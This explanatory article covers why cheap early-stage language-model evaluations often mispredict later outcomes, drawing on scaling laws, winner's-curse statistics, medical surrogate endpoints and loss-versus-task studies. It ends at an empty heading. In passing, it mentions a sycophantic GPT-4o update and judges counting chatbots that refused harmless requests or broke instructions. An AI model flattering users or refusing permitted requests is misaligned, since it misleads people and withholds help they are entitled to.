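# Why cheap early-stage evaluations of language models often fail to predict expensive late-stage results

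## What is measured at each stage of building a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers build one in stages that together take weeks or months. At every stage they make choices, such as which training data and settings to use, which saved version to carry forward, and which version to release. They would most like to base these choices on how well the finished product will work for people, but that result is expensive to measure and comes last, so they use cheaper measurements that are available earlier. The cheaper measurement is a proxy, and the result it stands in for is the target. Many measurements are both. For instance, a benchmark score is the target of a small trial run and a proxy for what users will later think of the model.

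### Loss, perplexity and scaling laws

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model is trained on billions or trillions of tokens by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. The basic measure of progress is cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p over text kept out of training, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next token. The loss is measured in nats.

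Perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A loss of 2.0 nats is a perplexity of e^2.0, or about 7.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it had 7.4 equally likely tokens to choose from. A loss of 1.9 is a perplexity of about 6.7. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Loss falls smoothly enough as models grow that researchers fit formulas to it, called scaling laws. The most common form, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also use, is

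L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. If α is 0.3, using ten times as many parameters halves the second term. A developer can train a set of small models, fit the constants, and predict the loss of a model that is too expensive to train more than once. Lourie and colleagues fitted their laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on a single graphics processor (GPU).

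### Trial runs

Small models also let developers compare options directly. The Allen Institute for AI used them to decide how much web text, academic writing, code and mathematics to include in the training data for its Olmo 3 models, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters. As Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*, the institute trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens of a different mix, with about five models for each data source under comparison. It scored these models on a set of tasks, fitted a regression for each task to predict the score from the mix, and then searched for the mix with the best predicted average.

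The score was bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability that the model gives to a correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. It is closely related to the pretraining loss but is computed on answers instead of ordinary text. Ettinger and colleagues used it because very small models often do no better than chance when scored on accuracy.

A common approximation is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, training one of these trial models took about one two-millionth of the computation used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model.

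Researchers usually measure training compute in GPU-hours, one GPU running for one hour. In the experiments of *LinMix* (2026), another study of how to mix training data, a 30-million-parameter trial model took 0.2 GPU-hours and a 100-million-parameter one took 1.7. The target models took 233 GPU-hours at 1 billion parameters and about 1,700 at 4 billion. But researchers train many trial models, and a batch of 1,024 of the 100-million-parameter models used about 1,800 GPU-hours, slightly more than one run of the largest target model.

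Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models made up about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. Their estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are roughly 23% and 12%. The rest includes trial runs, but also basic research, synthetic data generation and models that were never released. Still, the cost of a single cheap experiment is a poor guide to the total cost of experimentation.

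### The full pretraining run

Once the data and settings are fixed, the developer trains the full-size model and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate points. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs. That time includes two short final phases, one on higher-quality data and one on long documents. Ettinger and colleagues put the whole project, from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished assistant, at 56 days and $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Smaller models cost far less; the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cost about $35,000 each, including later training stages.

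During the run, the developer watches the loss and tests checkpoints on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For multiple-choice questions, benchmark accuracy is the share on which the model gives the correct option the highest probability. For mathematics or programming, it is usually the share of problems solved. The scores help the developer decide which checkpoints to keep. In the training phase that used higher-quality data, the Olmo team trained two versions in parallel, merged them, and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoint.

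### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. For this stage, the Olmo team tried four learning rates (the size of each training step) in parallel, on 256 GPUs each, for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. In the next stage, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. A full set of trial runs for that stage needed only about 18 hours, but an unstable cluster stretched the work over several days.

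In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule assigns each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Software can often check answers to mathematics or programming problems. No such check exists for ordinary conversation, so developers may use a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt.

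Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, trained reward models of this kind for Meta's social chatbots. Their basic version gives every answer a single score r, and under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training the reward model adjusts the scores so that the answers people chose are likely to win. Meta's team then used its reward models both to supply rewards while training the language model and to estimate how often a new model's answers would beat the old model's.

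During reinforcement learning, developers use rewards and benchmark scores to choose settings and checkpoints. The first Olmo 3 run at 32 billion parameters took about five days. The team later continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Even at this stage, developers make many of their decisions on smaller models. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the large one.

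### Automatic grading and human comparison

Developers put a finished candidate through offline evaluation, meaning any test that does not expose live users to it. Simple programs do some of the grading, such as running unit tests on code or counting words. For qualities that no simple program can check, developers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades a single answer or picks the better of two. Meta's team used LLM judges to count, among other things, how often a chatbot broke its instructions or refused a harmless request.

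Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has an internal benchmark built from its own engineers' real requests. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains that automated graders score the results. For version 4.1 of the benchmark, Cursor lists average costs of $0.08 to $48.11 per task for producing the answers, depending on the model and its effort setting. Developers use such scores to reject weak candidates and to catch regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one.

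Human comparison is slower. In Nie and colleagues' tests, trained annotators chatted with a character and saw two replies at each turn, one from the new model and one from the old. The software then continued the conversation with a randomly chosen reply, regardless of which the annotator preferred, so that the history would not favour either model. The result is a win rate, where 50% is a tie.

Arena leaderboards do the same thing in public. A visitor to the site Arena types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and a statistical fit turns the votes into a rating for each model. The site, originally called Chatbot Arena, first used Elo, the chess rating system, in which a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64% and a lead of 10 points about 51%. Elo updates ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight, which suits players whose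 strength changes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group that then ran the site, announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies many reward models. Arena still rescales the results to the range used in chess.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a rating needs at least 1,000 votes to stabilise, and typically more. Developers can enter several unreleased versions under anonymous labels and see the results privately, so they may use the votes to help choose which version to release.

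### Live experiments and release

The last test before a general release is usually an A/B test. The developer randomly assigns users to the current model or the new one and compares what the two groups do. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the change of model.

Meta's chatbot team typically gave each group 10% of traffic and measured two results over seven days. Breadth is the average share of the measurement periods in which a user was active, and depth is the average amount of activity among users who had any. Such experiments compete for users and time, and *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, reports that a typical one resolves only a handful of the comparisons that teams want. The results inform the decision to launch, but a week of activity is itself a proxy if the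 company cares about whether people are still using the product months later.

Release can then be quick. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached all users in two days and took about a day to withdraw. After release, the remaining decision is whether to keep the model or return to the previous one, and developers base it on users' behavior and complaints.

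### Level, ranking and direction

People who call a proxy "predictive" can mean different things. They may want to predict the target score itself, such as the accuracy a full-size model will reach, to judge whether the model is worth building. They usually measure this by prediction error, the gap between the predicted and actual scores. They may instead want to rank options, such as ten candidate datasets, in which case predictions that are all ten points too high still give the correct ranking.

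A team may instead want to know whether an edit to an existing product's instructions will leave users better or worse off. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, uses a customer-support agent as an example. The offline test checks whether sampled replies resolve a ticket correctly, but the outcome that matters is whether the customer's problem stays solved for seven days, with no hand-off to a human and no second contact. Teams usually validate such a test by checking that its grades match human grades on single answers, or that it ranks a varied set of models the way people do. Schultzberg argues that neither check establishes that an edit that raises the test score will also improve the customer outcome.

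For rankings there are several measures of success, and they can give very different impressions of the same proxy. Take four invented models:

| Model | Proxy score | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 44 |
| C | 60 | 66 |
| D | 62 | 64 |

The ordinary correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. Here it is 0.99. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes. Spearman's version, the ordinary correlation computed on the ranks, is 0.8. Kendall's version is the number of pairs of models in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, and only C and D are in the wrong order, so Kendall's figure is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

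Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that the proxy and the target rank in the same order, here five out of six, or 83%. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) used it to test how well small training runs identify the better dataset in each of the 300 pairs formed by 25 pretraining datasets. Without ties, it is Kendall's figure rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores 50% on average. It counts all pairs equally, but a team about to release one of these four models cares mostly about the top pair. The proxy ranks D first, so the team would release D even though C is better on the target.

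## Why can a score that tracks quality overall fail to pick the better of two models?

A benchmark score can have a correlation of 0.9 with users' ratings across models of every size and still be little better than a coin flip for choosing between two candidates of the same size. Four statistical problems can cause this: the candidates may be too close together, the score may be connected to the ratings only through other proxies, chance may have raised the apparent winner's score, or the score may measure something other than what the ratings measure. These problems need different remedies. For example, a larger test set reduces the effect of chance but doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

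### Candidates that are close together

Put the proxy and the target on scales where each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A correlation of 0.9 then means that

target = 0.9 × proxy + scatter

where the scatter is everything about the target that the proxy does not predict. The variance of the target, which is the square of its standard deviation, splits into 0.9² = 0.81 from the proxy and 0.19 from the scatter.

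Now take only candidates of one size, whose proxy scores have a fifth of the original spread. The part of the variance that comes from the proxy shrinks to 0.81 × 0.2² = 0.032, but the scatter stays at 0.19. The proxy now accounts for 0.032 out of 0.222, or about 15%, and the correlation is the square root of that share, 0.38. In general,

r = R·u / √(1 − R² + R²·u²)

where R is the correlation over the full range, r is the correlation in the narrow group, and u is the proxy's standard deviation in the narrow group divided by its standard deviation over the full range. Statisticians call the problem restricted range. They more often use the formula in reverse, to estimate R from r, and Personality Project's *rangeCorrection*, a function in a statistics package, does this under the name Thorndike Case 2.

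If both scores follow a normal distribution and have correlation r, decision accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.9 gives an accuracy of 86%, and 0.38 gives 62%. Accuracy falls because the choices are harder, even though the proxy is no worse.

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) used results from more than 200 models to measure how well pairs of benchmarks agreed on the models' order. Benchmarks agreed less about models that were adjacent in a ranking than about models drawn at random, and the difference grew as the groups being compared got smaller. They almost never agreed on the top three. With only a handful of models, the measured agreement was also unstable. Its standard deviation across random sets of models approached 0.25 on Kendall's tau, so a benchmark could look excellent or mediocre depending on which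 models its makers had tested.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes to a company. Its ranking of 12 models had a rank correlation of 0.92 with a ranking based on real changes. The same five models led both lists, and the same three trailed. But the model in second place on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes, where the models in fourth to eighth place all scored between −1.18 and −0.98. The benchmark is good evidence about which models belong in the top group, but only weak evidence for choosing among them.

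People also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a score because it poorly ranks the candidates it helped select. A university that admits only applicants with high exam scores may find that the scores barely predict grades among its students, and conclude that the exam is useless. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called this a "time-honoured fallacy". The exam may have kept out weak applicants, whose grades the university never sees. Similarly, a developer who tests 100 data mixes in small trial runs and trains only the best five at full size cannot judge the trial runs by how well they ranked those five.

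The formula assumes that the overall line and scatter also hold inside the narrow group, which is not always true. Schultzberg constructs a case with two groups, one centred at −3 on both the proxy and the target and the other at +3. Within each group, both scores have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. Pooling the groups gives a correlation of 0.9, from which the formula would predict about 0.55 within each group, but the actual correlation there is zero. If the groups were small and large models, the proxy would only separate small models from large ones.

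### Chains of proxies

Developers seldom know how well loss predicts users' preferences. More often, one study relates loss to a benchmark and another relates the benchmark to preferences. Say that each correlation is 0.7, counting a lower loss as a better score. On standardised scales,

loss score = 0.7 × benchmark + a

preference = 0.7 × benchmark + b

Here a and b are the parts of loss and preference that have no correlation with the benchmark. Each has a variance of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The correlation between loss and preference is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, plus the covariance of a and b. A covariance cannot be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, which is also 0.51. So the correlation can lie anywhere from −0.02 to 1. For any two links r₁ and r₂, the limits are

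r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The middle value, 0.49, is correct only if a and b are unrelated, and they might not be. Loss and preference might both improve as a model's prose becomes more fluent, which a multiple-choice benchmark doesn't measure. Loss would then predict preference better than 0.49 suggests. It would predict preference worse if, for example, adding encyclopedia articles to the training data lowered the loss and made the answers stiffer without affecting the benchmark.

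Counting pairs of models gives the same result more simply. If two measures are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.7 means that they order about 75% of pairs the same way (a decision accuracy of 75%). Suppose loss has this correlation with the benchmark, and the benchmark has it with preference. Each step then reverses about a quarter of the pairs. If both steps reverse the same pairs, the reversals cancel and loss orders every pair as preference does. If no pair is reversed twice, loss orders about half of all pairs wrongly.

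If two scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, they must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. But this holds only when both correlations come from the same set of models, and published correlations usually do not. Perlitz and colleagues reported a Kendall correlation of 0.81 between Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages several benchmarks, and the exam-style benchmark MMLU. They reported 0.76 between MMLU and the votes on Chatbot Arena. Ignoring ties, this means that MMLU ranked 9.5% of model pairs differently from the leaderboard and 12% differently from the arena. On a single set of models, the leaderboard and the arena could therefore disagree on at most 21.5% of pairs, which would give a Kendall correlation of at least 0.57. The reported figure was 0.36, probably because each comparison used its own random sample of 20 models.

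A developer may find that loss correlates with benchmark scores across models of many sizes, and that benchmark scores correlate with preference across finished products. Because these correlations come from different sets of models, they don't guarantee any minimum correlation between loss and preference.

### The winner's curse

Scores are noisy because a benchmark has a limited number of questions and because training runs that differ only in random seed produce slightly different models. The highest-scoring candidate therefore tends to be a good model whose score is also inflated by chance.

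If the true quality of 25 candidates has a standard deviation of 1, and each is measured with noise that also has a standard deviation of 1, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, because the variances add. The highest of 25 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring candidate's measured score is about 1.97 × 1.41 = 2.8 above average. Only half the variance in measured scores comes from differences in true quality, so on average only half of that lead does too, and the candidate's true quality is about 1.4 above average.

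The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences rather than noise. The top-scoring model's score tends to overstate its quality. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

On a benchmark of 500 questions, the score of a model that gets about 60% right has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Suppose 25 candidates average 60%, their true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and their errors are independent. The winner will score about 66%, but the same model will score about 63% on a fresh set of equally hard questions. If the team uses it to replace a product whose true accuracy is 64%, the product will get worse while the team believes it improved by two points. The same arithmetic applies when a developer tests many private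 variants on an arena and publishes the best rating.

Choosing the top scorer is still sensible. The winner in the first example is 1.4 above average, against 1.97 for the candidate that is truly best. To do better, a team can measure more carefully or try more candidates:

| Use of the measurements | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 25 candidates, measured once each | 2.78 | 1.39 |
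| 25 candidates, measured four times each | 2.20 | 1.76 |
| 100 candidates, measured once each | 3.55 | 1.77 |

With 100 measurements in total, the two plans find almost equally good models, but the plan with 100 candidates overstates the winner's quality by four times as much. This matters if the team plans to use the score as a forecast. Repeated measurements also need independent noise, because running the same model on the same questions again removes only the randomness in its answers.

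Noise can also make a good proxy look poor. In an example from Schultzberg, the true effects of changes on an offline test explain 60% of the variance in their true effects on users. The offline results have a reliability of 0.8 and the A/B tests have a reliability of 0.5, so the measured offline results explain only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24%, of the variance in the A/B results. A team looking at its past launches would see a correlation of 0.49, although the correlation between the true effects is 0.77.

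### Measuring something else

In the examples of noise, the proxy was right on average. A proxy can also measure something other than the target, in which case more data gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Schultzberg gives an example with an LLM judge. The old version of a product answers 63% of requests correctly, and the new version 65%. The judge wrongly passes 5% of the bad answers from both. It passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the judge is less accurate on their style. The old version's pass rate is 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55%, and the new version's is 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30%. The new version therefore scores a quarter of a point lower even though it is two points better, and grading more answers would only make the wrong result look more certain.

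Schultzberg also analysed 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy, using an LLM judge's ratings of how clearly each headline told readers what they would get to predict clicks. Both measurements were fairly reliable (0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for clicks). After correcting for the remaining noise, differences in the ratings accounted for about 2% of the variance in the effects on clicks. The ratings and the target were deliberately mismatched, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding information, so the result is not evidence against LLM judges in general. It does show that a reliable test can predict little when it measures something other than the target.

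Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a clinical trial uses in place of how patients feel, function or survive. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) describes two drugs for irregular heartbeat. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, so doctors prescribed them to more than 250,000 Americans a year. A trial with about 2,000 patients later compared the drugs with a placebo and found that they tripled the death rate.

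The Normal Hematocrit Trial is an even closer parallel to model evaluation. In it, 1,233 patients with kidney failure received either a standard or a high dose of a drug that raises haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red blood cells. Across the two groups, each 10 extra points of haematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death, and the correlation was also strong within each group. The high dose raised haematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly by causing blood clots.

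In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard that would rule out such surprises. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, explains that the surrogate must predict the outcome and also capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction. Haematocrit fails this standard because patients with the same haematocrit did worse on the high dose.

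A treatment can make an outcome worse even if it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) is one of several attempts to find conditions that rule out this surrogate paradox. In a hypothetical example, an edit to a customer-support agent's instructions raises its test score by one point, and each point means that two more customers in every 100 get their problem solved. But the edit also slows replies, so three more customers in every 100 give up waiting. Overall, the agent solves one fewer problem per 100 customers.

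Applied to language models, Prentice's standard requires two models with the same proxy score to have the same expected result on the target, however they reached that score. A loss of 2.0 would have to predict the same usefulness to users whether it came from more parameters, different data or a longer training run. This is demanding, and even for medicine *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard "very high, and probably unrealistic".

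A more practical approach is to collect many past trials and check whether each treatment's effect on the surrogate predicted its effect on the outcome. Fleming and Powers cite blood pressure as a successful surrogate. The evidence came from randomised trials with 500,000 patients in total, and researchers checked each class of drug separately. Even so, effects on blood pressure predicted effects on stroke very well, on heart attacks less well and on heart failure poorly.

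A measure that predicts the benefits of one kind of treatment may not predict those of another. Cholesterol levels had been a good guide to the benefits of statins. Torcetrapib, a drug that works differently, also improved cholesterol levels, but more of the patients taking it died, and the trial ended early. Similarly, evidence that loss is a good guide when developers change a model's size doesn't show that it is a good guide when they change the training data. Developers need evidence for each kind of change and for each result they want to predict.

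### Telling the causes apart

A developer can tell these explanations apart using proxy and target results for the same models, plus some repeated measurements. The developer first measures the proxy again with new questions and new training seeds. If noise was the main problem, the winner's lead will shrink, and the averaged scores will pick the better model more often than the single scores did.

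If averaging does not help, the developer can check how the proxy's accuracy changes with the size of the gap between two models on the target. If the only problem is that the candidates are close together, the proxy will pick the better model about 50% of the time for the closest pairs and much more often for distant ones. Another possible problem is a weak chain of proxies. Loss may predict the benchmark, and the benchmark may predict preference, while loss fails to predict preference in the same models. The developer can detect this only by comparing loss with preference directly.

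A proxy that measures the wrong thing does not get better at picking the better of two models as the gap between them widens, and may get worse. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, found proxies that improved with the gap and proxies that did not. They made 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned each one, and sorted the 1,225 possible pairs by how far apart the fine-tuned models were in performance. One proxy, the base model's accuracy at answering questions from supplied documents after seeing five worked examples, was right about 50% of the time on the closest fifth of pairs and about 90% on the most distant fifth.

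Perplexity became less accurate as the gap grew. Across all pairs, it picked the better model only 33% to 38% of the time, depending on the task. Random noise and a narrow range of candidates can lower a proxy's accuracy towards 50%, but not consistently below it. A probable cause is that perplexity measures next-token prediction, while some versions had learned to fill in missing passages instead. When Zeng and colleagues computed perplexity on missing passages, it picked the better model in 61% to 70% of pairs.

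## Does a lower pretraining loss mean better results on tasks?

Among models trained on the same data, those with a lower pretraining loss usually have better average results across tasks. Loss predicts the score on any single task much less reliably, and when models are trained on different data, the one with the lower loss can do worse.

### Forecasting a task score in two steps

Before training a large model, developers often predict its benchmark score in two steps. They first use a scaling law to predict the model's loss from the planned compute. Then they use a second fitted curve, called a downstream scaling law, to predict the score from the loss.

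Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested this method on 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their formula for the loss is

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η)·C^−η

where C is the compute, M is the number of training tokens per parameter, and the other letters are fitted constants. This is the usual scaling law for parameters and data, rearranged on the assumption that the two exponents α and β are equal. Their formula for the task is

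error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here the error is the share of questions the model gets wrong, ε is the error of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ are fitted constants. With invented values of 0.9 for ε, 3 for k and 0.7 for γ, a loss of 3.0 gives an error of 53%, a loss of 2.5 gives 38%, and a loss of 2.0 gives 16%.

Any mistake in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted task error. In this example, a developer who expects a loss of 1.95 but gets 2.0 will underestimate the task error by 2.6 percentage points, even if the second formula is perfect.

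Gadre and colleagues predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using smaller runs that took a twentieth of its compute. They warned that errors on individual tasks can be difficult to predict. They had also chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten points above chance. Fitting the formula that predicts loss took about 100 GPU-hours, but fitting the formula that predicts task error took about 1,000 because it needed a larger model.

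Some researchers leave out the middle step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from compute with the formula

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tasks so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. They fitted it to smaller runs and predicted models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In their comparison, the direct forecasts were off by 2.0% of the true score on average, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 6.4% and 6.7%. For a model that scores 60%, that is the difference between missing by about one point and missing by about four. The two-step curves often fitted the small runs closely but did worse beyond them, which Krajewski and colleagues attribute to errors compounding from one step to the next.

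So task accuracy can be predictable, but they showed this only under specific conditions. They scaled up one training recipe on one data mix, with 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted the curves only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. When they trained models on web text alone, scores on code and mathematics fell to about chance.

### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' collection and looked at each one separately. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

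| Pattern | What happens to the task score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It tends to improve, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It stays almost flat, then rises steeply |

On an inverse task, a developer who picks the model with the lowest loss picks the worst one. If small models are all on the flat part of the curve for a breakthrough task, a developer can't predict from their scores when the rise will come, and a forecast based on them will greatly underestimate a large model's score.

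The average of 17 tasks could still be forecast accurately because irregularities in single tasks can cancel out. One of the 17 was CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and its curve was nonmonotonic. A developer who cares about overall ability can use the average, but one building a product for a single kind of work needs to check that task.

The 39% comes from one collection of models and tests, and another collection could give a different figure. Lourie, Hu and Cho also examined ten tasks that *DataDecide* had run on a separate collection of models, and three of them gave different results from before. CommonsenseQA now followed a clean curve. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no longer showed a trend, because the *DataDecide* models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. MMLU improved in both collections, but the shape of the curve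 and the amount of noise differed. The two collections used different architectures, prompts and, for CommonsenseQA, numbers of answer options.

Some of the irregularity may also come from tests that were too hard for the models. Gadre and colleagues selected only 17 of the 46 tasks, and a task on which every model guesses will show no trend until someone trains a better model. Faulty tests can also cause irregularity. Lourie, Hu and Cho left out a social-reasoning benchmark because a version of the testing software that Gadre and colleagues had used contained incorrect answers for it.

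### Changing the text used to measure loss

A developer comparing models trained on different datasets has to measure their loss on the same text, and the choice of text can change which dataset looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, which also includes code and books. They measured each model's loss on web text from C4 and on code in 100 programming languages, and plotted both losses against scores on CoQA, which tests how well a model answers questions about a passage.

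The RedPajama models scored better on CoQA than C4 models with the same loss on web text, but worse than C4 models with the same loss on code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons, and only the losses changed with the text used to measure them.

A likely reason is that the RedPajama models were trained on code. Suppose that a C4 model and a RedPajama model both score 40% on CoQA. Their losses on web text are 2.9 and 3.0, so RedPajama seems better because its model reaches the same score at a higher loss. Their losses on code are 2.5 and 1.6, so by the same reasoning C4 seems better. To choose which dataset to buy or build, a developer needs to know what score each one produces for the same training budget, which neither comparison shows.

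The text used to measure the loss can also change the size of a difference between datasets. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, the two datasets followed the same curve when the loss was measured on web text. When it was measured on code, C4 appeared to be much better.

### Holding the training data fixed

Earlier in 2025, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, had found that the relation between loss and task performance is much more stable if the training data stays the same. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and changed one part of the training at a time. For each setup, they fitted a curve of the form

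task loss = K·(text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

Text loss is the loss on ordinary held-out text, and task loss is the loss on the correct answer to a benchmark question. E₁ and E₂ are the lowest values the two losses can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, while changing the model's size, the length of text it could process or the optimiser settings had almost no effect. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, had a small effect. So did the architecture, even though the comparison included Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which replaces the transformer's attention mechanism with a running summary of the text.

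They also compared Llama and Mamba models of about 420 million parameters directly, after each had trained on about 8 billion tokens:

| Training data | Architecture | Loss on text like the training data | Average loss on five kinds of text | Average loss on task answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
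| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The models trained on the Pile had the lowest average loss on text, but did far worse on task answers than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu contains web pages selected for educational content, so it is probably more similar to exam-style questions.

Within each dataset, the two architectures were much closer but did not match exactly. On FineWeb-Edu, Llama had a lower average loss on text than Mamba but a higher loss on task answers, and the same happened with a smaller pair of models. The gap of 0.16 between the two architectures is small compared with the gap of about 0.8 between Mamba models trained on different datasets, but it could matter to someone choosing between two good candidates.

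Lourie and colleagues call this relation the perplexity-capability correspondence in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They rely on it for research that changes the model and keeps the data fixed, and say that research on data probably needs other methods. For example, a developer can use loss to compare two well-tuned architectures trained on the same text, but can't assume that the dataset with the lower loss will also produce the better model.

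The correspondence also seems to hold when developers stretch a limited supply of text in different ways. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that runs with several such methods, at several sizes, fell on a single curve of task performance against loss. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models trained on altered copies of the text had a lower loss and a better average score than the baseline, but ranking the eight models by loss gave a slightly different order from ranking them by accuracy.

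In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) trained two conventional models with 3 billion parameters each on the same 250 billion tokens. One was wide and had 128 layers, and the other was narrower and had 512. The wide model reached a clearly lower training loss, but its average score on 14 benchmarks was 52.2, about the same as the deep model's 52.3. The wide model did better on eight of the benchmarks and the deep model on the other six, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the deep model scored 38.1 and the wide model 35.3.

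Chen and Wei saw a similar mismatch when they compared a conventional 512-layer model with their own design, which places the normalisation layers differently. These layers keep the network's internal signals at a workable size. At the lowest learning rate tested, the conventional model had a slightly lower training loss, but its average task score was 49.5, against 50.5 for the new design.

These score differences are too small to show that a lower loss made the models worse. A gap of 0.1 points is effectively a tie, and the deep model's lead of 1.2 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval is two problems out of 164. But the wide model's clear advantage in loss brought no overall advantage on the tasks, which is harder to explain away. The models were also unusually deep, and Chen and Wei measured task scores, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers. Developers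 who change an architecture this much should therefore test it on tasks as well as measure its loss.

### Why accuracy can jump while loss falls smoothly

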